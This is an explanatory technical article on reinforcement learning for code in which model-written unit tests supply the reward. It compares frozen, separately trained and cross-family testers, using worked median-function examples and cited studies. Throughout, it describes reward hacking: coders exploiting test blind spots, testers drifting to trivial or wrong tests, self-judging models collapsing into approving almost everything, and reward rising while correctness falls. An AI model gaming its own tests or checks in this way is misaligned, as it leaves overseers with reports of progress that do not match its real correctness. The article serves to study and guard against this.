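# Frozen, separately trained and cross-family test generators in reinforcement learning for code

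## How model-written tests become a reward, and how they can weaken

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model to write programs by trial and error. The model writes several programs for a problem, a computer runs them against tests, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The tests are usually unit tests, each of which pairs an input to a function with the output the function should return. People can write these tests, but writing good ones takes a lot of work. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks usually have only three to five tests per problem, too few to tell a correct program from one that handles only common inputs. Language models can write tests with little human work, so several research groups now let a model write the tests that the reward depends on.

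A reward based on model-written tests measures agreement between programs and tests, which can rise because the programs got better or because the tests got easier. In co-adaptation, the code writer and the test writer change together so that reward rises faster than correctness. When the tests themselves become easier to pass, this is called collusive weakening, though the term does not imply that either model intends it.

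Researchers have tried three ways to separate the model that writes tests from the model that writes code. They freeze the test model's weights, train it separately with its own objective, or use a model from another developer's model family. How much each method helps depends on where in the training loop the problem starts.

### The training loop

Each round begins with a problem statement, such as "return the median of a list". The model in training, called the policy or the coder, writes a group of programs to solve it. The tester, which may be another model or the same model under a different prompt, writes a suite of tests. In *Code-A1*, the coder writes eight programs per problem, and each suite has five tests, each a single line asserting that a function call returns a stated answer. A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs the programs against the tests and records each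 pass or fail in a table with one row per program and one column per test. In the simplest version, a program's reward is the share of passes in its row. The training algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy's weights.

Many of these systems perform the update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same problem. If program *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

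*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely. It limits the size of each step and penalizes the model for moving far from a reference copy. Researchers are still revising this method. *Range-GRPO* (2026), for example, builds on a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation.

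Because rewards are compared only within a group, tests affect the policy only when they lead to different rewards for programs in that group. *RePO* (2025) notes that the advantage is zero when all samples receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from a suite that every program passes.

### Validity and discriminating power

A test is valid if its expected output is right for the stated problem. A valid test's discriminating power is how often wrong programs fail it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with three model-written tests for one problem: one has a wrong expected output, one is correct but so simple that careless programs pass it, and one is correct and demanding.

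A test asserting that the median of [7] is 7 is valid but catches almost no mistakes. *Safurai 001* (2023) contains an example of the opposite fault, a useful input with a wrong expected output. A coding assistant wrote a correct median function but annotated a sample call on [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] with the output 15.0, when the right answer is 8. The input is unsorted and has even length, so with the right answer it would expose several common mistakes. With 15.0 as the expected output, the test fails the programs that make those mistakes, but it also fails every correct program. It therefore doesn't distinguish between them, which is why the definition counts only valid tests.

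Test accuracy and the ability to catch faults can move in opposite directions. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples of tests. Its test accuracy, measured over five samples, fell from 16.29 to 14.76, while its mutation score, which reflects how well tests catch deliberately altered programs, rose from 22.30 to 29.45. In the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting both the share of correct programs and the share of faulty programs that a suite rejects. A high rejection rate for faulty programs means little if the rate for correct programs is also high.

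How much invalidity can a reward tolerate? The 2025 co-evolution paper, whose system goes by the name CURE, has a formula for it. Let *p* be the share of tests that are valid, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and *b* the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. Assume that correct programs pass every valid test and fail every invalid one, and that the tests are independent draws. Then, as the number of tests grows, a correct program almost surely outscores a wrong one if and only if

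*p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b* > 0.

Suppose half the tests are valid and the valid ones catch a given wrong program 40 per cent of the time. The reward still favours a correct program over the wrong one if the wrong one passes fewer than 40 per cent of the invalid tests. It usually does, because a random wrong expectation seldom matches a wrong program's output. But when the tests and the program share the same error, the program passes those invalid tests, and the reward can favour it over a correct one.

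### Eight programs for the median

As a prompt in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) states the standard rule, the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle numbers, so the median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 2.5. Suppose the policy writes eight programs, of which three follow this rule. Another three sort the list and return the element at the halfway position, which is right for odd lengths but gives 3 for the list above. The last two crash on any input.

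The table shows the reward each kind of program receives from four test suites, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. Every even-length list in the table has two different middle numbers.

| Suite | Three correct programs | Three that fail on even lengths | Two broken programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-length lists only | 1.00 (+1.29) | 0 (−0.77) | 0 (−0.77) |
| Odd-length lists only | 1.00 (+0.58) | 1.00 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.73) |
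| Three odd-length lists, one even | 1.00 (+0.87) | 0.75 (+0.24) | 0 (−1.67) |
| Even-length lists, with the upper middle number as the expected answer | 0 (−0.77) | 1.00 (+1.29) | 0 (−0.77) |

With even-length lists, three programs pass, and all three are correct. With odd-length lists, six pass, and the update pushes the policy towards the faulty programs as strongly as towards the correct ones. Every test in the odd-length suite is valid, but the suite has a blind spot, which is a kind of wrong program that the tester's tests accept.

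The mixed suite contains a list that exposes the fault, but the faulty programs still score above the group average because the two broken ones lower it. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in instruction following, where a model scores answers against a checklist. Partial credit gives a denser signal there, but it can also reward incomplete answers. The paper likens its checklist to a set of unit tests. In code, a developer can avoid the effect by rewarding only programs that pass the whole suite.

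### Exploitation, rewriting and shared ignorance

An odd-only suite can do damage in different ways, depending on whether the tester changes during training. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) makes this distinction for an image model that both produces pictures and judges them. The policy can exploit the blind spots of a fixed judge, or training can change the judge itself. The distinction also applies to code because it depends on which weights change, whatever the model produces.

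In the exploitation case, the tester writes only odd-length lists for this problem, both before and after training. In an idealised version of the update, the policy stops producing the two broken programs and keeps the others in the same proportions, so half its output is correct and half fails on even lengths. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 1, while the share of correct programs rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent. The share of programs that are faulty but pass rises by the same amount. Every program now earns full reward, so the advantage is zero and the policy stops learning on this problem while half its output is still faulty.

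*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model. At the optimum, training favours accepted answers over rejected ones but does not change the relative odds among accepted answers. The paper then shows how practice departs from this, using a toy task of single-digit multiplication and a fixed checker that accepts certain wrong answers. Before training, about 13 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer was specific to one of the 64 problems, training cut that share to 2.5 per cent. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16 per cent, though results varied so much between runs that the rise might be chance. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. This happens because all problems train the same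 weights, so a habit rewarded on many problems is reinforced by all of them. The experiment did not involve programs, but if the result extends to code, a tester that misses even-length lists on one problem does limited harm, while one that misses a whole class of inputs on every problem does much more.

Rewriting the tests can raise the reward without any change to the programs. Suppose the tester starts with tests on even-length lists, and three of eight programs pass. A few hundred updates later, it writes only tests on odd-length lists, and six of the same eight programs pass. The average reward doubles from 0.375 to 0.75.

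Model-written tests can weaken most directly when the coder and tester share weights. Chen and Pan blocked the reward signal from adjusting their judge directly, but when the judge shared weights with the generator, the generator's updates still changed it. According to Dash and colleagues, a policy scored by a fixed external judge can raise its reward only by producing outputs that the judge already scores highly, whereas a model that judges itself can also become more permissive, in the extreme approving almost everything ("always-yes collapse").

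A tester with its own weights may still learn to write easy tests if its own reward favours them. The CURE paper warns that rewarding a tester whenever correct programs pass its tests encourages trivial tests, since the assertion about [7] would always earn the full reward. CURE instead rewards a test for each wrong program that fails it, provided all the correct programs pass it. In CURE's main setting, the coder's reward comes from ground-truth tests, so easier model-written tests would not raise it.

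The policy may exploit gaps in the tests while the tester also starts writing weaker ones, and the reward curve rises in either case. Programs and test suites saved during training can be used to distinguish the two. If the newest programs score better on the original suites but improve less on an independent measure of correctness, the policy has been exploiting gaps in the tests. If the original programs score better on the newest suites, and those suites accept more wrong programs, the tester has weakened.

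Even before the first training update, the coder and tester may misread a problem in the same way because they learned from similar data or are the same model. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gives an example similar to the median case, in which a model attempts a mathematics problem about a list that does not contain its own median. Such a list must have an even number of elements, but the model started by assuming an odd number and made the same assumption in several other attempts. A tester that did this would produce the odd-only suite without any training pressure. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) describes a wider tendency of models to overlook invalid inputs and edge cases, and proposes drawing tests from an external specification.

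The last row of the table shows the worse form of shared ignorance. Here the tester does include even-length lists but wrongly expects the upper middle number, the same mistake three of the programs make. Three of the eight programs pass, as many as with the good suite, but all three are wrong, so the policy learns to avoid the correct answer. CURE's condition fails here because wrong programs routinely pass invalid tests. Liang and colleagues caution that agreement among several models can also preserve a shared misunderstanding, and they want requirements, trusted reference programs or human judgement to anchor the labels.

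Shared blind spots also give the policy errors to exploit. If the coder and the test generator both overlook a kind of error from the start, the coder's programs already contain it, so the policy does not have to discover it by chance.

### What can be separated

"Separate" can refer to at least five properties of a tester, and the three remedies alter different ones.

| Property | Freezing the tester | Training it separately | Changing its family |
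|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay fixed while the policy's change | Its own, with its own updates | Its own from the start |
| Objective | None during the coder's training | Its own | Unchanged, unless someone also trains it |
| Model family | Unchanged | Unchanged | Different |
| Sight of the code | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Time of writing (live or cached) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

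The remedies can be combined. In *Code-A1*, the coder and the tester start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of one model's weights) and then train towards opposed goals, so they differ in weights and objective but share a family. *ATGen* (2025) uses a specially trained tester to reward a coder, and reports that reward climbs higher than with an off-the-shelf tester, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The median table is a reason to treat that comparison with care, because the two testers write different tests and the higher reward may come from easier ones.

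Whichever of the three remedies developers use, they also choose whether the tester sees the code. In white-box testing the tester reads the candidate program, while in black-box testing it has only the problem statement. A tester that can see a program returning the halfway element of a list has good reason to try a list of four, which has no single middle element. But the program can also mislead it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the repaired version. For one model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, 2.32 per cent of tests written from the buggy code treated the buggy behaviour as correct and 4.54 per cent caught the bug, compared with 0.30 and 7.72 per cent of tests written from the repaired code. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) had found a similar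 gap, with bug detection averaging 7.1 per cent across models from incorrect code and 13.5 per cent from correct code. It also found signs that models are less misled by their own code than by code they didn't write, which complicates the case for hiding programs from a tester of the same family. Hiding the program may not be enough anyway, because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a description generated from buggy code still carries the bug's assumptions even if the tester never reads the code.

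When the tests are written is also a separate choice. A live tester, which may be frozen, writes new tests throughout training, while a cached suite is a fixed set of tests written before training and reused in every round. If the cached suite for the median function happens to hold only odd-length lists, even-length lists go untested for the whole run, whereas a frozen live tester might include a list of four on its next attempt. Training updates cannot weaken a cached suite, but the suite also cannot adapt as the coder's mistakes change. As they change, both cached suites and frozen live testers can become less accurate or less useful, which is called staleness.

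## What goes wrong when coder and tester share weights

One model can write both the programs and the tests, with a different prompt for each. Dash and colleagues point out that this avoids the need for a separate judge and works even when no stronger judge is available. But every training update changes the tester as well as the coder, and the damage depends on whether the reward applies directly to the tests.

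### Two ways to raise one reward

For a given problem, let *P*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *Q*(*t*) the probability that it writes test *t* without seeing the program. Both depend on the same weights. Let pass(*c*, *t*) be 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is

*J* = Σ *P*(*c*) *Q*(*t*) pass(*c*, *t*),

summed over all programs and tests. The gradient of *J* is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest. By the product rule, it splits into two sums, one over programs and one over tests:

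∇*J* = Σ *R*(*c*) ∇*P*(*c*) + Σ *S*(*t*) ∇*Q*(*t*).

Here *R*(*c*) is the chance that program *c* passes a test drawn from the tester, and *S*(*t*) is the chance that a program drawn from the coder passes test *t*. The sum over programs (the coder term) raises the probability of programs that pass the current tests, and the sum over tests (the tester term) raises the probability of tests that the current programs pass.

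Take the eight median programs again. Three are correct, three return the upper middle number on even-length lists, and two crash. Suppose a share *q* of the tests use odd-length lists and the rest use even-length lists with the right expected output. Correct programs pass every test and the three faulty ones pass only the odd-length tests, so the average reward is

*J* = 3/8 + (3/8)*q*.

| Share of tests on odd-length lists | Average reward | Share of programs that are correct | Reward of a correct program minus that of a faulty one |
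|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0 |

The reward doubles although the programs stay the same. The reward's slope, 3/8, is the share of programs with the fault, so the more often the coder makes a mistake, the stronger the incentive to stop testing for it. Easier tests also weaken the coder term, because they shrink the gap in reward between correct and faulty programs.

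The tester term can improve tests too. A test with a random wrong answer fails almost every program, so training makes such tests rarer. But the term favours whichever answer the programs give most often, right or wrong. In the example, the correct median and the upper middle number are tied at three programs each. If the coder made this mistake more often than it got the answer right, the tester term would favour tests that expect the wrong answer.

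### When the reward trains only the coder

The tester term has an effect only if the trainer rewards the model for writing tests that programs pass. More commonly, the trainer uses the pass rate to reward only the programs, and the tester changes as a side effect.

Write *C* for the coder term and *T* for the tester term. A small step of size η along *C* changes the expected reward by approximately

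η(*C* · *C* + *C* · *T*).

The product *C* · *C* is the gain from changing the programs and is never negative. The product *C* · *T* is the effect of the same update on the tests. It is positive if the update makes the tests easier for the current programs, negative if it makes them harder, and zero if the two roles have separate weights. If the trainer also rewarded the tests for being passed, the change would include *T* · *T*, which is never negative, and training would push steadily towards easier tests. Without that reward, the tests may become easier or harder.

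Drift towards easier tests is still plausible. If training rewards programs that return the upper middle number, the model may also start to give that number as the expected output in its tests, because it uses the same weights to work out the answer in both roles. Chen and Pan's image experiments showed that a judge can change in this way even when it isn't rewarded directly.

The closest measurement for code is of interference between roles in general, rather than between coder and tester specifically. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs, pick the better of two programs and repair failing ones. All three tasks updated the same adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. A comparison run trained only on writing programs. Both runs took their reward from the fixed tests of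 MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, so the model could not inflate its reward by writing lenient tests.

After five iterations, the model trained on all three tasks had moved about 34 times as far from its starting behaviour as the comparison model (a KL divergence of 0.0822 against 0.0024), even though its training penalized such movement more heavily. The average length of its programs fell from 185 to 95 tokens, while the comparison model's stayed near 180. On HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 problems, the three-task model scored 77.07 per cent and the comparison model 79.63. That gap is about four problems in a single run, too small to count for much. The three-task model's shared adapter also received more updates, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not compare the models at equal numbers of updates, so some of the movement may come from extra training. They suggest giving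 each role its own adapter but did not test this.

### A measured collapse in instruction following

The clearest measured collapse comes from instruction following, where a model judges answers against a checklist instead of running tests. In May 2026, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained a version of the company's Command R7B model on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B then answered the instruction and judged its own answer against each question, and its reward rose with the number of yes verdicts. The researchers measured real progress with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts scored by fixed rules.

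Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues say this is consistent with always-yes collapse, where the judge approves almost everything.

They give two causes. The first is correlated priors. The judge starts with the same biases as the writer, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the model produces most easily. A judge that does well on a general set of examples can therefore do badly on the answers it has to score during training. A coder that returns the upper middle number and a tester that expects it would have the same problem. The second cause is gradient coupling. When the weights are shared, the training objective does not distinguish better answers from a more permissive judge. This corresponds to the tester term in the split above.

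A run judged by a frozen copy of the starting model helps to separate these causes. That judge had the same biases but could not become more permissive, and IFEval stood at 73.8 per cent after 200 steps. Shared biases may have been enough to prevent any gain, but the steep fall seems to require a judge that changes. Dash and colleagues write that the unprotected run optimised both roles jointly, but they do not specify whether the judge's yes verdicts themselves earned reward or changed only through the shared weights.

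To stabilise training, they first had the model judge each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. They then added three safeguards:

- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a judge on answers whose correct verdicts are already known. This gives it a standard that does not depend on its own current opinions.
- **Replayed examples.** The model trains as a judge on its own recent answers. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75 per cent of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5 per cent are. Items in between are left out.
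- **A penalty on approvals.** When an answer fails the checklist as a whole, training lowers the rate of yes votes on any item that received at least one. The penalty skips answers that pass everything, so that it doesn't punish deserved approvals.

The IFEval score was 74.77 per cent with labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty. A weaker penalty gave 75.56, which suggests that the strong one also suppressed some correct approvals. Adding replayed examples raised the score to 76.27, and using eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.02.

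These runs lasted only 100 steps, against 400 for the run that collapsed, so they do not establish that the safeguards prevent collapse over longer training. They also all used labelled examples, which are the only safeguard based on outside evidence. The replayed labels and the penalty both depend on the model's own votes. Many GRPO systems also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. None of the runs did this, and it might have slowed the collapse.

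The gradient argument applies equally to code, but the collapse may differ in size and speed. A judge can approve anything by answering yes, whereas a computer runs each test, so a lenient tester has to find tests that the programs really pass. However, the checklist fixed which requirements the judge examined, while a tester chooses its own inputs and can leave out those that would expose bugs.

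### Two code systems built on one model

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen et al., 2025) describes Sol-Ver, a training method that uses almost no outside evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, writes the coding problems, solutions and tests, and no reference solution, human-written test or stronger model checks them during training. If at least one solution passes every test in a suite, Sol-Ver treats both the solution and the suite as correct. In the first round, only 45 per cent of the problems had such a solution.

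The model then learns from these agreed pairs in two stages. It first imitates the agreed solutions and tests, then trains on preference pairs of a better and a worse output. The worse solution is a program that failed the agreed tests, and the worse test has the same input as the better one but a different expected answer. The preference stage therefore cannot teach the model to replace an even-length list with an odd-length one. The imitation stage could, because easy suites are more likely to produce agreement.

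Sol-Ver has several rules to counter that. The model reasons through each expected answer several times, and the most common result is kept. Sol-Ver also selects tests that exercise as many branches of the solution as possible and have varied expected outputs, so a program that always returns "True" cannot pass. These rules help against trivial suites but not against shared mistakes. If most attempts at the median of an even-length list give the upper middle number, that wrong answer is kept. Branch coverage does not help either, because a program that sorts the list and returns the halfway element has no separate branch for even lengths, so odd-length lists alone would cover all of it.

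Even so, the tests improved. The table compares the starting model with the model after three rounds, using human-written tests not used in training. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Measure | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the human-written tests | 38.60% → 41.00% | 18.23% → 27.24% |
| Expected outputs that are right | 42.68% → 51.76% | 20.14% → 41.50% |
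| Wrong programs that the model's tests accept | 12.75% → 9.60% | 20.76% → 18.63% |

One example from Lin and colleagues is a function that converts seconds to whole minutes. For an input of 3,781 seconds, the model's expected output was 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and the correct 63 after the third.

The tests accepted fewer wrong programs as training went on, whereas collusion would have made them accept more. Sharing weights therefore does not always make tests more lenient, even without outside checks. However, the wrong programs came from the original Llama model, not the trained coder. The tests may have become better at catching old mistakes while missing the ones the coder still makes, which are the ones that affect its reward. Three rounds of filtered training also put less pressure on the tests than hundreds of reinforcement learning steps would.

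*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) has more outside evidence and shares less between the coder and the tester, which use the same underlying model but have separate adapters. If the underlying model stays frozen, as it normally does with adapters of this kind, training the coder cannot change the tester, and the product *C* · *T* is zero.

ACE's tester writes only inputs, with no expected outputs, so it cannot train the coder towards a wrong answer. A program fails if it crashes or exceeds its time or memory limit. Training favours inputs that make some programs fail and others succeed, and discourages trivial inputs that make none fail. If every program fails, ACE discards the input as probably invalid.

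These tests would miss the median fault, though. A program that returns the wrong middle number runs normally on a list of four, so only the dataset's ground-truth tests, not ACE's tester, can distinguish it from a correct program. Huang and colleagues write that the training loop needs no ground-truth code, but it does use ground-truth tests. To enter the coder's training data, a program must pass at least 80 per cent of them and run normally on at least 30 per cent of the tester's inputs.

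After five rounds, the share of CodeContests problems solved on the first attempt rose from 41.7 to 46.7 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 23.2 to 29.3 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. In separate comparisons with the smaller model, the full system scored 34.8 per cent, and replacing the trained tester with one that wrote tests from randomly varied prompts lowered the score to 30.7. The paper does not explain why the full system scored so much lower here than in the main results, so the comparison is better evidence that a trained tester helps than of how much it helps.

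Huang and colleagues also warn that the coder could learn to wrap its programs in code that catches every error. Such programs would not crash on the tester's inputs, but they would be no more correct. Separate adapters do not prevent this kind of exploitation.

### Does a model that sees its own code write trivial tests?

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues argue that a single model that can read its own programs before testing them will write trivial tests for easy rewards, because the reward for passing code offsets the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion. They support the claim by citing earlier work on reward tampering in language models, not by running an experiment of their own.

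Seeing the program makes it easier for the tester to earn reward. The tester can work out what the program returns and use that as the expected output, rather than guessing from the problem statement which inputs most programs handle. When the task is to find a list's median, for example, it could expect 2.5 for [1, 3, 2, 5] from a correct program and 3 from a faulty one, and both would pass. Checking the expected outputs against a reference solution prevents this, but the tester could still choose an input as easy as [7].

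Whether the model would do this depends on how the trainer assigns rewards. If a program and its tests share one reward, easy tests raise it. If the trainer rewards programs for passing and tests for exposing faults, and credits each reward only to the text that earned it, the tests get no reward for letting programs pass. Shared weights could then weaken the tests only as a side effect. The offset that Wang and colleagues describe therefore requires a particular reward scheme as well as a shared model.

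For comparison, they also trained a single model in both roles. To prevent reward hacking, they hid the programs from it when it wrote tests. The model did not collapse, and its average coding scores at three sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (55.88, 64.67 and 70.39) were close to those of models trained on human-written tests (56.23, 65.14 and 70.37). At the middle size, its tests also became more accurate (from 20.93 to 29.64) and better at catching altered programs (from 42.55 to 50.92).

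In *Code-A1*, safeguards other than hiding the code may have protected the single-model setup. As in the paper's other experiments, a reference solution corrected wrong expected outputs, and the tester earned part of its reward by exposing faults. The paper also compares separately trained testers with and without access to the code, but this measures how useful the access is, not whether a single model would abuse it.

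Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the claim. It would train one model on code, let it read its own programs when writing tests, reward it when the programs pass those tests, and track how many wrong programs the tests accept. Sol-Ver comes close in its formal definition, which gives the tester the candidate program, but in the procedure Lin and colleagues describe, the model works out expected outputs from the problem statement and the input.

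In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) used GRPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model as both coder and tester. In one variant, a test earned full reward whenever all the correct programs passed it, which a trivial test easily achieves. With this reward, the model averaged 33.91 per cent on five coding benchmarks, compared with 30.18 before training and 33.51 when trained only as a coder. The average was 35.94 when they instead rewarded tests for separating better programs from worse ones.

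The lenient reward thus removed most of the benefit of training a tester but did not harm the coder. This is expected, because the coder's reward came from the dataset's tests, so easy model-written tests could not raise it. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without the dataset's tests to future work, noting that it would have to deal with "permissiveness collapse", their term for the drift towards trivial tests.

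In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) produced a collapse on a code task, though it involved predicting what programs print rather than writing tests. One model proposed short Python programs and then predicted their output. In the relevant runs, a prediction earned more reward the more it agreed with the model's other predictions for the same program, whether or not it was right. When every proposed program entered the training data, the model's predictions for each program soon agreed almost completely, while its accuracy fell from about 14 per cent to below 1 per cent. The gap between reward and accuracy peaked within roughly 200 steps.

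Filtering the training data to include only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice prevented this. Accuracy rose to 67 per cent under the same reward, which still never used the right answer. Without the filter, even rewarding correct predictions failed in Python, because the data filled up with programs whose output was unpredictable. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output. There, rewarding correct predictions kept accuracy near its starting level of 53 per cent without a filter, while rewarding agreement reduced it to 38 per cent in one run and 18 per cent in another.

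## What freezing the tester blocks and what it leaves open

A frozen tester keeps the same weights while the coder trains, so *Q*(*t*), which in the shared model's notation is the probability that the tester writes test *t* for a given problem, does not change. The tester term *T* is therefore zero, and so is *C* · *T*, the side effect of the coder's training on the tests. Individual tests may still vary from round to round, but training cannot make easy ones more frequent.

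When the tester is frozen, the reward can rise only because the programs change. More of them may be correct, or more may be wrong in ways the tests accept. Freezing does not affect which of these happens.

The coder can still influence a frozen white-box tester, because the tests depend on the program the tester reads. The experiments on buggy code found that a model that reads a faulty program is more likely to write tests that treat the fault as correct. Training could therefore favour programs that mislead the tester. The coder can't influence the tests this way if the tester sees only the problem statement.

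### The median example with a frozen tester

If a frozen tester writes only odd-length lists for the same eight median programs, six earn a reward of 1: the three correct programs and the three that return the upper middle number on even-length lists. The two that crash earn 0.

An idealised training step multiplies each program's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

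*P*new(*c*) = *P*(*c*) · exp(η*R*(*c*)) / *Z*.

Here *R*(*c*) is the program's reward, η sets the step size, and *Z* is the rescaling factor. Suppose η is set so that one step doubles the weight of a program that passes every test and leaves the weight of a crashing program unchanged.

| Steps | Average reward | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
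| 1 | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each step multiplies the ratio of correct to faulty programs by exp(η × the difference in their rewards). The difference is zero, so the ratio stays at 1:1, and correctness rises only because the crashing programs disappear. The tests rejected two of the five wrong programs at the start but reject none of the wrong programs that remain at the end.

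A few invalid tests would break the tie. Suppose one test in ten uses an even-length list and gives the upper middle number as the expected output. The faulty programs still earn 1, while the correct ones earn 0.9, and the ratio of faulty to correct programs doubles every ten steps. After 30 steps the ratio is 8:1, the average reward has risen from 71 to 99 per cent, and correctness has fallen from 37.5 to 11 per cent. If those tests gave the right answer instead, the ratio would shift just as fast towards the correct programs. A frozen tester's rare even-length tests can therefore determine which kind of program becomes more common, if its other tests do not distinguish the two.

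### When reward rises and correctness falls

Real training may not preserve the ratio, even when no tests are invalid. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it shifts towards wrong answers. They assume a fixed verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct answer, and they treat training as continuous movement along the exact gradient instead of separate steps.

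Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then *p*(1 − *q*). If training changes *p* by a small amount d*p* and *q* by d*q*, correctness changes by

(1 − *q*) d*p* − *p* d*q*.

The first part is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. If the loss exceeds the gain, reward rises while correctness falls. In the median example, acceptance rises from 75 to 100 per cent, so correctness would fall only if more than 62.5 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong.

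To find when *q* grows, Moya and colleagues sort the answers into correct ones (*G*), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For each group, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a change to the weights makes the group more likely fastest. The wrong share of accepted answers grows if and only if

(*s*H − *s*G) · (*s*G − *s*N) + *q* |*s*H − *s*G|² > 0.

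The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. It reflects how much wrong answers contribute to the update, and it grows as they make up more of what the verifier accepts. The first term, leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. Suppose the crashing median programs are unusually long. Training then favours shorter programs, and the faulty median function is shorter than the correct one because it has no branch for even-length inputs. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, it outweighs the hack bias.

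The simplest case gives each kind of program its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability. The logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct accepted programs then changes at the rate

(1 − *p*)(*p*H − *p*G),

where *p*H and *p*G are the shares of all programs that are wrong but accepted and that are correct. Two equally common kinds stay level. Otherwise the commoner kind pulls ahead, because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often.

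Unlike the idealised step above, the gradient rule does not preserve the starting ratio of correct to faulty programs. Suppose that two of the eight median programs are correct, four are faulty and two crash. The idealised step would raise correctness from 25 to 33 per cent. Under the gradient rule, correctness falls to about 14 per cent by the time 99 per cent of programs pass. With four correct programs and two faulty ones, the same rule raises correctness from 50 to about 85 per cent. A frozen tester's blind spot is therefore most dangerous on problems where the coder already makes the matching mistake more often than it writes a correct program.

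Moya and colleagues found that the outcome similarly depended on the starting point in contextual bandits, simple learning problems where the model chooses one response to each prompt. When 10 per cent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 per cent, correctness first improved and then declined, and at 50 per cent it declined throughout.

The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40 per cent answers that it rejected. After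 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

The demonstrations contained as many correct answers as wrong accepted ones, as in the median example, yet almost all the output was wrong by the end. Copying the printed answer is easier than applying the rules and works on every prompt, so each success reinforces the same habit. Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their multiplication task. The digit experiment made the shortcut unusually easy, and few programming problems include a wrong answer that the tests accept. But a coder can also have habits that work across many problems, such as ignoring empty inputs when the tester never generates them.

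No monitor can reliably detect this from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove it by swapping which accepted answers are correct and which are wrong, which leaves every verdict, reward and update unchanged. For example, if the median problem had asked for the upper middle number, the odd-length tests would have produced the same record, but the right and wrong programs would have swapped places. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the policy moves, but by the same argument it cannot guarantee that wrong answers become rarer and correct ones do not.

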